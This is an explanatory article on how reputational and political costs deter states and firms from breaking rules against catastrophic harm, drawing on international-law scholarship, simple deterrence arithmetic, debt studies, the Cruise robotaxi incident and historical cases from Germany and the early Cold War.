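# Political and reputational costs of breaking rules against catastrophic harm

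## What are political and reputational costs, and who imposes them?

Political and reputational costs are the losses a state or firm suffers when it breaks a rule and others respond by trusting it less or withdrawing their support. They come on top of any fine, trade ban or other formal penalty, and sometimes take its place. They particularly interest lawyers who study why states obey international law. States seldom punish one another directly for breaking it, as Blandford observes in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (2011), so the expectation that a selfish government will comply often depends on a vague estimate of how much a bad reputation would hurt it. Reputational harm is also a concern for companies whose products can kill, and it matters most when the violator knows that a breach could cause deaths on a very large scale.

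Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, faced small formal penalties for withholding information about a crash compared with the losses that followed exposure. On 2 October 2023, one of its driverless cars in San Francisco ran over a woman whom another driver had knocked into its path. The car stopped, failed to detect her underneath, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's written report to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, omitted the dragging. Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for this and other incomplete reports. Federal prosecutors obtained a further $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, 2024). California's utilities commission imposed its maximum penalty, which Claims Journal (2024) put at $112,500, or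 $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million. California also suspended the company's driverless permits, twelve people left by Cruise's own account, including the chief executive, and the company laid off about a quarter of its workforce. GM eventually stopped funding robotaxis altogether (KQED, *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*), though it gave other reasons for that decision.

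The fines were direct sanctions: penalties that someone deliberately imposes for the breach. A reputational cost is what a violator loses because others now expect worse conduct from it. A political cost is a loss of support, office, influence, alliances or regulatory goodwill that follows a breach. Reputational and political costs overlap a good deal, since people who expect worse of a government often stop backing it, but either can occur without the other. Judith Kelley's *Scorecard Diplomacy and Reputation* (2017) recounts how the revelation that American soldiers had abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq led to protests at home and reduced support for the president. That was a political cost, regardless of what foreign governments concluded about American promises. Some losses fit more than one category. California's suspension of Cruise's permits was a direct sanction, but one of its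 stated grounds was that Cruise had kept quiet about the dragging, and a regulator that still trusted the company might have imposed a lighter penalty.

### Retaliation, reciprocity and reputation

For states, the usual starting point is the work of the legal scholar Andrew Guzman. He assumes that governments are selfish and have no attachment to law as such, and asks why they would still comply. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, summarises Guzman's answer as three forces. Retaliation is the fear of direct sanctions from others. Reciprocity is the fear that others will stop keeping their side of the bargain. Reputation is the need to look trustworthy to find partners later.

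Reciprocity suits deals in which each party can withdraw a benefit from the other. It fails when the injured state cannot exclude the violator from the benefits, or when retaliating in kind would be absurd. No government can credibly threaten to mistreat its own people because another government mistreats theirs. Retaliating in kind would be just as absurd for many rules against catastrophic harm. For example, a country whose neighbour runs an unsafe virus laboratory gains nothing by making its own laboratories unsafe.

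Retaliation has a different weakness. The punisher bears the burden, while every state that benefits from the rule shares in the result, so each would rather leave the job to someone else. Thompson calls this the sanctioners' dilemma and adds a risk that he thinks Guzman underrates, which is that other states may mistake the punishment for aggression and turn against the punisher. In his model, the would-be punisher loses *v* from a breach, *m* in money and effort from punishing it, and a further *p* if other states oppose the punishment. If it expects their support, it punishes when *v* > *m*. If it expects their opposition, it punishes only when *v* > *m* + *p*. The threat deters when the punishment would hurt the violator more than compliance does. Other states find it riskier to support the punisher when the rule is vague or the violator's conduct is ambiguous, so hiding a breach well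 protects the violator both by delaying discovery and by making punishment look like bullying. Thompson is nonetheless more hopeful about enforcement than Guzman, because a powerful state may gain so much from a rule that it will bear the whole burden of defending it, and international institutions can lower *p* by vouching for the punisher's motives.

Guzman emphasizes reputation most. In *Reputation and International Law* (2006), he argues that it works through bargaining. A state with a good record makes credible promises, and other states concede more in return for them. A breach signals that the state is willing to ignore the law, so its next promise wins smaller concessions. How much smaller depends partly on whether other states had expected it to comply. He describes reputation as only "a thumb on the scale", which a strong enough motive will outweigh. In an earlier article, he had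 concluded that reputation has little effect on compliance with the laws of war and arms agreements, where motives are strongest.

Blandford objects that this counts only the treaties a violator fails to get. A state that breaks a promise about security may also find that its rivals arm and form alliances against it, and that other governments refuse informal favours it relies on, such as votes at the United Nations, military bases and permission to fly over their territory. Kelley defines reputation more broadly still, as the opinion others hold of a state's conduct and character in general, which governments value partly for its own sake. This wider definition better suits breaches that endanger life, because the neighbours of a government that has hidden a weapons programme worry more about what else it might do than about whether it will honour a trade deal. But with such a broad definition,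 almost any later misfortune can be mistaken for a reputational cost.

### Who reacts, and what they can withhold

A breach has political or reputational costs only if someone who matters to the violator reacts to it. For a state, Kelley lists these audiences as its citizens, its national elites, other governments and the global community. Cruise's account of its own troubles focuses on regulators, journalists, staff and the public, which gives a fair idea of a firm's audiences.

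| Violator | Audience | What the audience can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| State | Other governments | Treaties on good terms, aid, trade, alliances, votes, bases, overflight |
| State | International organisations | Membership and senior posts |
| State | Citizens | Votes, approval, acceptance of the government's right to rule |
| State | Political and official elites | Backing for the leader, careers for those they blame |
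| Firm | Regulators | Permits, the benefit of the doubt |
| Firm | Owners and investors | Money |
| Firm | Staff | Their work and their loyalty |
| Firm | Customers | Purchases |
| Firm | Press and public | Belief in the firm's account, tolerance of its product |

These audiences do not all judge by the same standard. Kelley describes reputation as the gap between what a state does and what a given audience thinks it should do, and foreign and domestic audiences may have very different ideals. Her example is Australia's practice of turning back refugees at sea, which other countries criticized but many Australians agreed with. A government in that position can lose standing abroad without losing votes at home.

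Leaders can also fear domestic audiences other than voters. In *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, Tomz (2009) describes interviews in which he and three students asked British members of parliament whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power after backing down from a military threat. Forty-six per cent named the democrat, but 32 per cent named the dictator and 22 per cent saw no difference. Some pointed out that dictators have nobody to share the blame with, depend on looking strong, and are often killed when they lose power.

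The woman under the Cruise car was a passer-by, so her injury was a third-party harm, meaning harm to someone who has no dealings with the violator. Passers-by can't punish a firm by taking their business elsewhere, because they aren't its customers. For the firm to face a penalty beyond what a court awards, some other group has to act on their behalf. In Cruise's case, a regulator was the first to do so.

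### Intent and scale

An audience's reaction depends partly on what it thinks caused the breach. An inadvertent violation comes from error, ignorance or lack of capacity. Guzman mentions a state in civil war that fails to comply with an environmental treaty because parts of the country are too dangerous for its officials. In a deliberate violation, the violator knows the act is a breach and chooses to commit it. A malicious violation is a deliberate one committed to harm others, or to gain something even though doing so puts them in grave danger. The violator usually conceals it, as when a government signs a ban on germ weapons but secretly keeps making them.

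Attribution means establishing who committed a breach and whether they did so on purpose. Their intent can remain unclear even after investigators have had broad access to the files. The law firm that Cruise hired to examine its conduct interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found that over 100 employees had known of the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff had meant to show officials a video of the whole event rather than describe it, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Federal prosecutors later charged Cruise with supplying a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation, and Cruise accepted responsibility.

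The two accounts can both be true, because the law firm looked mainly at the spoken briefings and the charge concerned the written report. The law firm's account calls for some caution because Cruise was its client. So does Cruise's admission to the prosecutors, which was part of an agreement that let the company avoid a trial and is therefore weak evidence of what any particular employee was thinking. Neither account suggests that anyone at Cruise wanted pedestrians hurt.

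The scale of a harm doesn't depend on whether anyone intended it. Carelessness in a laboratory could release the same germ as a planned attack and kill as many people. A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or destruction on a very large scale, and it is existential if it could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The 1918 influenza pandemic was catastrophic, killing tens of millions of people, but societies recovered from it. The distinction between catastrophic and existential harm matters for reputation because people have to survive the harm to impose a reputational cost.

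### Why the evidence is hard to read

Records of treaty breaches can understate voters' willingness to punish them, because leaders who expect punishment may comply. Suppose ten governments are tempted to break the same treaty, and voters in seven of them would remove a leader who did. Those seven leaders keep to the treaty. The other three, whose voters don't much care, break it and stay in office. A historian who studies only the breaches will find three violators who kept their jobs, and may well conclude that voters never punish breaches.

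Political scientists met this problem when studying audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home when they threaten another country in public and then back down. Tomz explains that leaders tend to avoid doing this when voters would react most harshly, so the costs stay "largely invisible". Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, used a formal model and computer simulations to show that tests relying on the costs leaders actually incurred understate both the average cost and the difference between democracies and other regimes. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, made a related point about military threats, arguing that the long debate over how often they work arose from a theory that ignored how states select themselves into disputes.

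So the costs may be large even when the record is full of mild consequences. Parties may also comply for reasons other than fear of disgrace. Guzman imagines Iceland and Lesotho signing a treaty not to invade each other. Both would comply perfectly because neither wanted to invade in the first place. A ruinous loss after a breach shows that the cost was real, but it didn't deter this violator, perhaps because it expected to stay hidden or thought the gain was worth the risk. To learn whether the example restrained anyone else, a researcher would need evidence of what other governments or boards considered doing and then decided against.

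Researchers can study how the public reacts to a breach by inventing one. Tomz gave 1,127 American adults a story in which one country invades its neighbour. In half the copies the US president stayed out, and in the rest he threatened force and then did nothing. The invader won in both versions. Thirty-three per cent disapproved of the president who stayed out, and 49 per cent of the one who made the empty threat. Tomz and his students then gave nearly the same story to British members of parliament and asked how voters would react. Of those who read the stay-out version, 15 per cent expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 59 per cent of those who read about the empty threat. Politicians do seem to expect disapproval, as they must for deterrence to work. But only 47 members took part in that experiment, the uncertainty range for the 44-point gap is 19 to 66 points, and disapproval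 in a survey does not mean a leader would lose office. Both experiments also concern broken threats, so it is safer to apply their method to broken rules than their figures.

Eighteen years after Fearon set out the theory of audience costs, Gartzke and Lupu found no compelling evidence for or against it in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*. A later paper, *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, uses a statistical model of leaders' choices to estimate both the costs they incurred and those they avoided. It finds audience costs under several kinds of regime, and larger ones in democracies. Such estimates depend heavily on whether the model describes leaders' choices correctly.

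The losses are also hard to separate because they tend to arrive together. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, note that when a hawkish public has pushed a leader into making a threat and the leader then backs down, the public's anger may have little to do with the broken threat, because it wanted the tougher policy all along. Kelley raises the same doubt about sanctions. A government that fears losing foreign aid may be worried about the money or the shame, and a penalty it could easily afford may still carry a stigma it cannot accept. She thinks the motives cannot be fully separated.

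The same problem arises with firms. Researchers who study many companies can compare the fall in share prices with the fines, but a single case allows no such comparison. GM said it left the robotaxi business because of the time and money it would need and because competition was growing. Cruise had made operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, and Ford had closed its own self-driving venture two years earlier, saying that profits were years away. GM's shares rose about 3 per cent after the announcement. GM might therefore have quit even without a scandal. But it had cut its spending on Cruise after the crash, and the rival company Waymo was expanding into new cities at the time, so others still saw a business there.

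## How can the fear of a bad reputation restrain a state?

Andrew Guzman's 2002 article, *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law*, argues that a government signing a treaty pledges its reputation as collateral, much as a borrower pledges a house. It rarely hands over anything that the other parties could keep if it cheated, but cheating would reduce the value of its later promises. The comparison isn't exact, because a lender who repossesses a house gets something for it, while a cheated government gets only a warning. But the warning doesn't burden the cheated government, whereas a sanction burdens whoever imposes it. Brewster's *The limits of reputation on compliance* (2009) identifies this difference as the basis of Guzman's optimism about treaties with many members. Every injured state can adjust its opinion of the violator, which may then lose many kinds of cooperation at once.

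In Guzman's simple model, complying with a treaty requires a sacrifice, which varies in size. Other states expect a government with a good reputation to comply if the sacrifice is no greater than *X*. They expect a government with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller amount, *Y*. Suppose *X* is 40 and *Y* is 15. If the sacrifice is 10, other states expect any government to comply, so complying earns no credit. If the sacrifice is 25, a breach by a government with a good reputation surprises other states, which then expect less of it. A government with a bad reputation can improve its standing by complying. If the sacrifice is 60, nobody expects compliance, so a breach does no reputational damage.

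In this model, the fear of a worse reputation can restrain a state when the temptation to break a rule is moderate, but the fear disappears when the temptation is very large. This is one reason for Guzman's doubts about arms control, which Blandford disputes. The model also assumes that observers know how much the violator would lose by complying. Guzman acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, and it is least realistic for secret breaches. If other governments believed that a neighbour would lose 25 by forgoing a weapon, and it actually valued the weapon at 60, discovering the breach would surprise them and damage the neighbour's reputation despite the size of the temptation.

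Guzman's 2002 article names four factors that determine how much a breach damages a state's reputation: the severity of the breach, the state's reasons for it, how many other states know of it, and how clear both the rule and the violation were. Each affects what observers can infer about the state's commitment to its promises. A government that slightly misses a target in a vaguely worded treaty may have read the text differently, but one that breaks a clear promise on a large scale, under little pressure, has shown that its promises do little to constrain it.

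A state that breaks a rule has some influence over what others infer from the breach. Morse and Pratt (2019) describe "international reputation management", in which governments that break rules offer their own account of the breach to limit the damage, while journalists, activists and other politicians offer accounts that blame the government more. Two governments that behave the same way may therefore suffer different losses, depending on whose account others believe.

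Governments also differ in how much a bad reputation would hurt them. A good reputation helps a state in each future negotiation, so Guzman expects a state that anticipates many of them to resist temptations that a more isolated state would give in to.

### How large a temptation can it outweigh?

Suppose a breach would gain a government *G*. Other states detect the breach with probability *p* = 0.5. If they detect it, they blame the government with probability *a* = 0.8, since it may still pass the breach off as an accident or as someone else's doing. Once they blame it, the government loses cooperation worth *c* = 10 a year, starting the following year. It cares about a loss next year nine-tenths as much as about the same loss now, so its discount factor *d* is 0.9. The total loss, *L*, is the sum of all the discounted yearly losses:

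*L* = *cd* + *cd*² + *cd*³ + … = *cd* / (1 − *d*) = 9 / 0.1 = 90

The expected loss from the breach is *p* × *a* × *L*, or 0.5 × 0.8 × 90 = 36. If it faces no fines or retaliation, a self-interested government will forgo a breach that gains it 20 and commit one that gains it 50.

This calculation assumes that the others never forgive. Suppose instead that a damaged reputation recovers with probability *r* = 0.2 in each year after the losses begin. The second year's loss then has only an 80 per cent chance of occurring, the third year's a 64 per cent chance, and so on:

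*L* = *cd* / (1 − *d*(1 − *r*)) = 9 / 0.28 = 32.1

The expected cost falls to 12.9, so the breach that gains 20 becomes worthwhile. A much slower recovery would have the same effect, since the threat no longer deters that breach once *r* rises above about 0.09.

Inspectors can also deter less when a state's reputation recovers. If the loss is permanent, raising the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the expected cost to 50.4, just enough to deter the larger breach, which gains 50. But if the reputation recovers at 0.2 a year, the expected cost cannot exceed 32.1, even when detection and blame are certain. Deterring the larger breach would then also require a direct sanction or a heavier yearly loss.

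States may forgive a violation when continuing to punish it would hurt them too. *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones 2002) gives a hypothetical example in which oil producers agree to limit output and to abandon the agreement forever if anyone cheats. One of them cheats because its president needs money to put down a rebellion, and the others return to full production. Later, the president tells them that her country has already lost more than it gained, and that everyone would be better off restoring the limits. The others have good reason to accept, and if everyone can foresee this offer, the threat of permanent punishment was never credible. The example concerns retaliation, and a government can easily keep a low opinion of another state without retaliating, but acting on that opinion still means turning down deals that might benefit it.

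### Separate reputations in separate fields

The yearly loss *c* depends on how far distrust spreads. Downs and Jones think many scholars overestimate the loss because they assume a state has a single reputation. They compare a state to a teenager who says he is an expert programmer and then fails at the basics of building a website. An employer who has just met him may also cancel plans to have him look after the house and pets. An employer who has known him for years and seen him do other jobs well will conclude only that he is bad at programming.

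Other states know an established state's record in a similar way. The burden of complying with treaties fluctuates, and differently from one treaty to another. A recession may make a government less able to repay its loans without making it more likely to mistreat prisoners. Downs and Jones therefore argue that a breach gives others reason to revise their expectations only about agreements whose burden is affected by the same or similar pressures and which the violator values no more than the one it broke.

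The condition about value follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a government has one agreement worth 5 to it and another worth 50, and the same pressures raise the burden of complying with both. If the burden of each rises to 10, the government breaks only the less valuable agreement. If the burden of each rises to 60, the government breaks both. Partners who see it break the agreement worth 50 should expect it to break the one worth 5, but if they see it break the one worth 5, they learn little about whether it will break the other.

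Downs and Jones illustrate this with the United States, which was behind on its dues to the United Nations while paying its NATO bills. Officials at each organisation based their plans on how reliably the United States had paid that organisation. When Haitian security forces turned away American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince, an American policymaker reportedly lamented the damage to American credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that the incident made anyone in Germany question the American promise to defend it, because nobody there thought the United States valued its commitments to Haiti and Germany equally. A small state that believed it mattered to the United States about as much as Haiti did would have had more reason to worry.

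Downs and Jones argue that reputation protects strong states more than weak ones when an agreement's benefits go to particular partners, as in trade and alliances, because betraying an important partner makes many others nervous, while betraying a minor one alarms only those of similar or lesser importance. When everyone shares the benefits, as with a cleaner atmosphere, the reputational damage depends on how much the violator values the agreement as a whole. Downs and Jones expect reputation to help most with trade and security, where the pressures that lead to a breach often affect other fields too. They expect it to help least with human rights and environmental rules, although they concede that their account leaves out damage to a state's social standing.

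Other states sometimes respond to a breach in one field by cutting cooperation in another. Downs and Jones attribute most such cases to coercion and give the example of the sanctions on Iraq for violating its agreement on weapons inspections. They suggest distinguishing coercion from lost trust by where the cuts fall. Governments that had lost trust in a violator would pull back where its next breach could hurt them most, while governments trying to change its behaviour would pull back where the violator would suffer most. The United States threatened to oppose China's entry to the World Trade Organization over human rights but did not threaten to keep it out of environmental or arms agreements, which suggests pressure rather than a general loss of trust. By this test, many of the losses that follow a famous breach are direct sanctions.

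If only 4 of the 10 units of yearly cooperation in the earlier example depend on trust in the relevant field, the permanent loss falls from 90 to 36 and the expected loss falls to 14.4, which is too little to deter the breach that gains 20.

Guzman replies that separate reputations can also make the threat stronger. If other states judge American promises on trade only by American conduct on trade, each trade decision affects that reputation more than it would if dozens of unrelated actions also counted. A government then has more reason to comply if it hopes for further trade deals, but less in a field where it wants little from other states. Guzman also doubts that the separation is complete. In his later book, which Brewster reviews, he compares a breach to a stone dropped in a lake, whose ripples are largest at the point of impact and weaken with distance.

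Breaking one agreement doesn't always damage a state's reputation in other fields in the way this comparison implies. Brewster gives the example of a Green party that wins an election. Other states might reasonably expect its government to comply more with environmental treaties and less with a trade agreement that restricts environmental regulation. A breach of the trade agreement would then reflect a change in policy goals rather than a general contempt for law. Guzman's reply does show that a state with separate reputations in different fields still faces some restraint, but that restraint applies only in fields where the state wants future cooperation.

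Even within the same field, other states may be unable to withhold cooperation from a state that breaks its commitments. Brewster points out that shutting a polluter out of climate agreements would harm the climate more than its original breach did, so other states may have to offer it aid or easier targets to keep it involved. She applies the same reasoning to threats to exclude a state from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. For treaties of this kind, the threatened loss has to come from another field, where Downs and Jones think a past breach is the weakest evidence of how a state will behave.

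Brewster accepts that a government might still want others to see it as a good member of the international community, but notes that this motive differs from the one in Guzman's theory, which concerns only whether a state keeps its legal promises. A government can keep all its promises and still have a bad reputation because it refuses to make any on the subjects others care about. *Rational Choice, Reputation, and Human Rights Treaties*, a review of Guzman's book, likewise concludes that explaining why states join human rights treaties requires a broader idea of reputation than Guzman's.

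### Governments with short horizons

The calculation so far has assumed that the state counts its losses in every future year. But a government decides whether to break a treaty, and Brewster argues that it need not care about losses its country will suffer after it leaves office. A government with two years left would count only the first two years of the loss, 9 and 8.1. Its expected loss is then 6.8, compared with 36 for a state that counts every future year. A government would have to expect to stay in power for about eight years to be deterred from a breach that gains 20.

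Few elected leaders can count on a long time in office. Gerhard Schröder governed Germany from 1998 to 2005, but most commentators expected him to lose the 2002 election, so Brewster warns against assuming that he planned for a long term. Political parties outlast their leaders and may restrain them in their final years, but parties also have elections to win. A secure dictator may look far ahead, while one facing a revolt may care about little beyond the next few months. A state can therefore become easier or harder to deter as its domestic politics change.

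A new government may also repair the damage. Brewster's example is the detention of terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay, which many commentators said had harmed the American reputation for respecting international law. If other countries blamed the views of the Bush administration, a successor with different views could restore trust fairly easily. If they blamed the American electorate, voters would have to repeatedly choose more moderate leaders. If they blamed a constitution that gives presidents great freedom in wartime, recovery might take constitutional change or a long record of restraint.

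Brewster concludes that a bad reputation attached to a country's institutions, though the hardest to repair, is a weak deterrent. If others blame the institutions whatever the present leader does, that leader has little reputation to protect by complying. The threat of a bad reputation is strongest when observers attribute the conduct to the current government and that government expects to remain in office. A reputation that recovers under a successor can still hurt a leader politically, because citizens and firms who want foreign cooperation back have a reason to replace that leader.

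Guzman accepts in his 2002 article that a new regime can sometimes escape the stigma of its predecessor's actions, though this depends heavily on the circumstances. Blandford adds that outsiders often understand little of another country's domestic politics, so its past record is a useful guide even after a change of leader. He also points out that in several of the states the West found most threatening when he wrote in 2011, including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, the real decision-makers had changed little for a long time. Brewster's objection about elections is weaker for those states, but her point about rulers who fear for their survival still applies.

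### Reputations for toughness

A government may also want a reputation that conflicts with one for keeping legal promises. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner accept that reputation helps explain why two states keep a bargain with each other, but they doubt that it can sustain large multilateral treaties, partly because states have other reputations to consider. A government that wants rivals to fear it may prefer to look tough or unpredictable, and may break a rule partly to show that the rule does not bind it.

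Guzman replies that this adds an opposing consideration but doesn't remove the first. He gives a similar answer to their argument that many treaties have become obsolete. Nobody expects states to comply with an obsolete treaty, so being able to break one without consequence is little evidence about treaties that still matter.

Guzman is right about the logic, but reputational damage can count against a breach without being large enough to prevent it. If looking tough were worth an extra 20 to the government in the earlier example, the breach that gains 20 would be worth 40, more than the expected cost of 36. How often this happens depends on how other states respond to displays of toughness. Blandford cites international relations research finding that states have more often joined forces against a threatening power than submitted to it. A wish to look tough is also a poor explanation for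 a breach that a government tries to hide, because a secret breach cannot frighten anyone.

### Tests on money and debt

The theory has so many conditions that it can be hard to prove wrong. Brewster gives the example of the steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002 in breach of world trade law. Someone using Guzman's theory could argue either that the tariffs damaged American credibility in every field for many years, or that they affected only later promises about politically sensitive industries such as steel. She argues that without an independent way to measure the loss, reputation can explain compliance and non-compliance equally well.

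Researchers can measure reputational effects better in international finance. Beth Simmons, in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade or run several exchange rates at once. Members choose when to accept it, and the IMF reports on their restrictions. Simmons compared the records of more than 100 countries over about three decades. Governments were more likely to comply when other countries in their region did, and she found competition for business a more plausible explanation for compliance than pressure from the IMF. This fits a reputational explanation, since a government that restricts payments while its neighbours keep their promises gives investors a reason to choose those neighbours instead.

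The governments that accepted Article VIII may, however, have been the ones that already intended to keep their payments open. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein used a statistical method that allows for unobserved reasons for joining, and found that the legal commitment itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year. They compared similar countries that did and did not accept the article, and again found that acceptance mattered. Their finding depends on the matched countries also being alike in ways that the data do not record. Even if Simmons is right, her study shows that commitment and regional example affect behaviour, and the role of reputation is inferred from that pattern.

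Research on government debt comes closer to measuring the loss itself, because lenders charge more interest to governments they distrust. Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007) uses three centuries of lending records to show that new borrowers generally paid higher interest than governments with a record of repayment, and that the difference shrank as they repaid their own debts. A government that kept paying through a depression could improve its reputation, and defaulting in good times did more harm than defaulting in a crisis. This is close to what Guzman's model predicts, since lenders changed their minds about a government when it did something they had not expected.

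Evidence also suggests that borrowers respond to the prospect of such losses. Downs and Jones cite William English's 1996 study of the American states that defaulted in the 1840s. Foreign creditors could not sue these states in federal court, yet most of the states eventually repaid. English found that the states that repaid could generally borrow again before the Civil War, while most of the others could not.

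Many governments have still defaulted, often without the excuse of a bad economy. Tomz and Mark Wright compared defaults with economic output from 1820 to 2004 in *Do Countries Default in "Bad Times"?* (2007). Output was below its trend at the start of roughly 60 per cent of the defaults. The prospect of more expensive credit did not stop the governments behind the other 40 per cent, which began in comparatively good years, when lenders should have been least forgiving.

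Debt is also an unusually favourable case for the theory. Lenders soon notice a missed payment and know who missed it, and charging a bad borrower more protects the lender as well as punishing the borrower. In the earlier example, certain detection and certain blame would raise the expected loss from a breach from 36 to 90. A government that secretly breaks a weapons treaty is much more likely to escape detection and blame than one that misses a debt payment.

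## Do catastrophic stakes make these costs weigh more or less?

Weapons treaties also differ from loans in how much is at stake, and for that reason Guzman doubted that reputation does much to uphold them or the laws of war. As Blandford notes, he has accepted that breaking a more important promise does more damage to a state's reputation. But the temptation to break it also grows, and Guzman expects this to outweigh the added damage. If he is right, reputation does least to uphold the rules whose breach could kill the most people.

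The laws of war may be stronger than he suggests. *Order within anarchy*, a statistical study of states' wartime conduct in the twentieth century, finds better compliance when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. But states that ratify may already have intended to comply, as von Stein argued about the IMF's rules. Reciprocity was also stronger when both sides had ratified, so some of the restraint probably came from fear that the enemy would respond in kind, regardless of world opinion.

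### Why a broken security rule alarms other states

Blandford objects that the largest losses from a broken security promise are the hostile alliances, rearmament and refused favours that follow when other states are afraid. He builds on the international relations scholar Stephen Walt, who found that states usually ally against whichever state threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. In Walt's account, the threat depends on a state's total resources, its distance, its capacity to attack and its apparent intentions. Other governments can observe a good deal about a rival's resources and weapons, but they have to guess at its intentions, and a broken security promise is one of the few visible clues.

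Fear alone does not produce an alliance, because governments may disagree about who is most dangerous, and none wants to commit troops and money against a threat that the others consider minor. Blandford borrows the idea of a focal point from the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who used it for a clue that helps people coordinate because each expects the others to follow it. In one of Schelling's examples, a bystander steps into a jammed intersection and starts directing traffic. Drivers follow his signals even though he has no authority, because the jam clears faster if everyone does. A security treaty can help governments coordinate in a similar way by marking certain acts as threatening in advance. When a state commits one of them, the other governments see it, and each knows that the others have seen it too. Blandford calls a breach that works this way a "security threat focal point".

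The losses that follow can endanger the violator's own security, so Blandford expects them to far exceed the loss of a treaty. Imposing them also partly avoids the sanctioners' dilemma, because a state that arms itself or finds an ally is protecting itself. But an alliance protects all its members, so each still has some reason to leave the spending to the others.

Blandford doesn't claim that these losses always outweigh the gain from a breach. He accepts that an invasion or an arms build-up would frighten other states even if no treaty forbade it, but he argues that it frightens them more when it breaks a promise. This is hard to test, because treaties tend to forbid the acts that states already find most frightening. His closest comparison is China, which by 2011 was developing cyber and anti-satellite weapons in fields with few rules. He thinks other states had not united against China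 partly because it had not crossed any clear line. But China was still much weaker than the United States, which could explain their failure to unite equally well.

### Germany before the two world wars

Europe had few such lines before 1914. In 1907, the British diplomat Eyre Crowe tried to work out whether Germany wanted to dominate Europe or only expand its trade. He saw an advantage in making clear which kind of expansion Britain would resist, but his best test was whether Germany went beyond the "legitimate protection of existing rights", which was too vague to serve as a warning. Belgium's neutrality was a much clearer rule, and Germany broke it in August 1914. Blandford cites research suggesting that this breach persuaded the British cabinet to enter the war, although German leaders had expected Britain to stay out.

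This case comes closest to separating the effect of breaking the treaty from the effect of the German threat, because the British cabinet was still divided when Germany was already at war with France and Russia. But the invasion of Belgium threatened to put a hostile power on the coast opposite England, which Britain would have opposed with or without a treaty. German leaders also did not foresee the political cost, so it could not have restrained them.

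Blandford gives more attention to the Munich Agreement. Between 1933 and 1938, Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles by rearming, moving troops into the Rhineland and annexing Austria. Britain and France complained but failed to organise an effective response. In September 1938 they agreed at Munich to let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Six months later he invaded what remained of the country. Britain and France did not punish him directly, but Britain promised to defend Poland, as France already had, and both declared war when he invaded it in September 1939.

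Germany's serious breaches of the Treaty of Versailles seem to count against the theory, because Britain and France did not unite effectively in response. Blandford responds that the treaty was obsolete by the 1930s. Guzman likewise notes that many western Europeans thought it too harsh and had higher hopes that Germany would keep the Munich Agreement. In his view, Germany's breach of that agreement destroyed its reputation and prompted the promise to Poland.

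But when Hitler invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia, he both broke a promise and took control of millions of people who were not German. Lord Halifax, the British foreign secretary, had thought nobody could question Germany's support for ethnic Germans abroad, and he had not believed that Hitler wanted conquest on a Napoleonic scale. The invasion would have undermined that view even if Hitler had signed nothing. Winston Churchill had called for an alliance against Germany in 1936 and 1938, after the earlier breaches. He and Halifax had seen the same treaty broken, so their different beliefs about Hitler's aims probably mattered more than the breach itself.

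Guzman argues that Hitler had no use for a reputation as a reliable treaty partner because he was bent on conquering Europe. Blandford replies that a new hostile alliance is a heavy loss for a state about to attack one of the alliance's members. Blandford makes a good point about the size of the loss, but the prospect of it did not deter Hitler.

The political scientist Daryl Press found that German leaders in the crises of the 1930s judged their opponents' threats by the balance of power and paid little attention to whether they had kept earlier commitments. Blandford points out that Press was studying reputations for resolve, and draws on psychological research suggesting that people attribute an opponent's welcome behaviour, such as backing down, to circumstances, but attribute unwelcome behaviour, such as breaking a treaty, to the opponent's character. This tendency might explain why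 Hitler's breach alarmed the British, but it is not evidence that he held back for fear of alarming them.

### The Soviet Union and its wartime agreements

The early Cold War provides better evidence of how a breach affects other governments, because American officials wrote down their reasoning. At the Yalta conference in February 1945, the Allies declared that all peoples had the right to choose their own form of government. In 1946, President Truman asked his special counsel, Clark Clifford, to assess how well the Soviet Union was keeping its agreements. Clifford and his assistant, George Elsey, collected reports from several agencies and listed fifteen agreements that they said the Soviet Union had broken at least in part.

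They proposed to forecast Soviet policy from this record, which is how reputation is supposed to work. They recommended that the United States reject disarmament while Soviet aggression remained possible, keep forces strong enough to confine Soviet influence to its existing area, and help democracies that the Soviet Union threatened. Clifford later said the memorandum contained the seeds of the Marshall Plan, which gave economic aid to Europe, and of the NATO alliance.

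Clifford had an obvious interest in saying so. Blandford also observes that Clifford structured the memorandum like a legal brief, so he may have listed the breaches to support a policy he already favoured. Elsey was more critical, recalling in 1970 that Truman had based too much of his attitude on the "rather narrow point" of whether the Russians kept agreements, when relations with them were a much broader matter. His complaint helps Blandford's case because he thought the breaches deserved less weight, yet still remembered how strongly they had influenced the president.

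The historian Melvyn Leffler argues that the American record was not very different, since both governments kept some wartime agreements and disregarded others, though he accepts that the Soviet refusal to allow free elections was a clear breach. If he is right, broken promises cannot fully explain why western Europe feared the Soviet Union and welcomed American protection. The Soviet army was also much closer. Churchill had secretly accepted Soviet dominance in Romania and Bulgaria in exchange for British influence in Greece, so what followed in those countries is unlikely to have surprised him.

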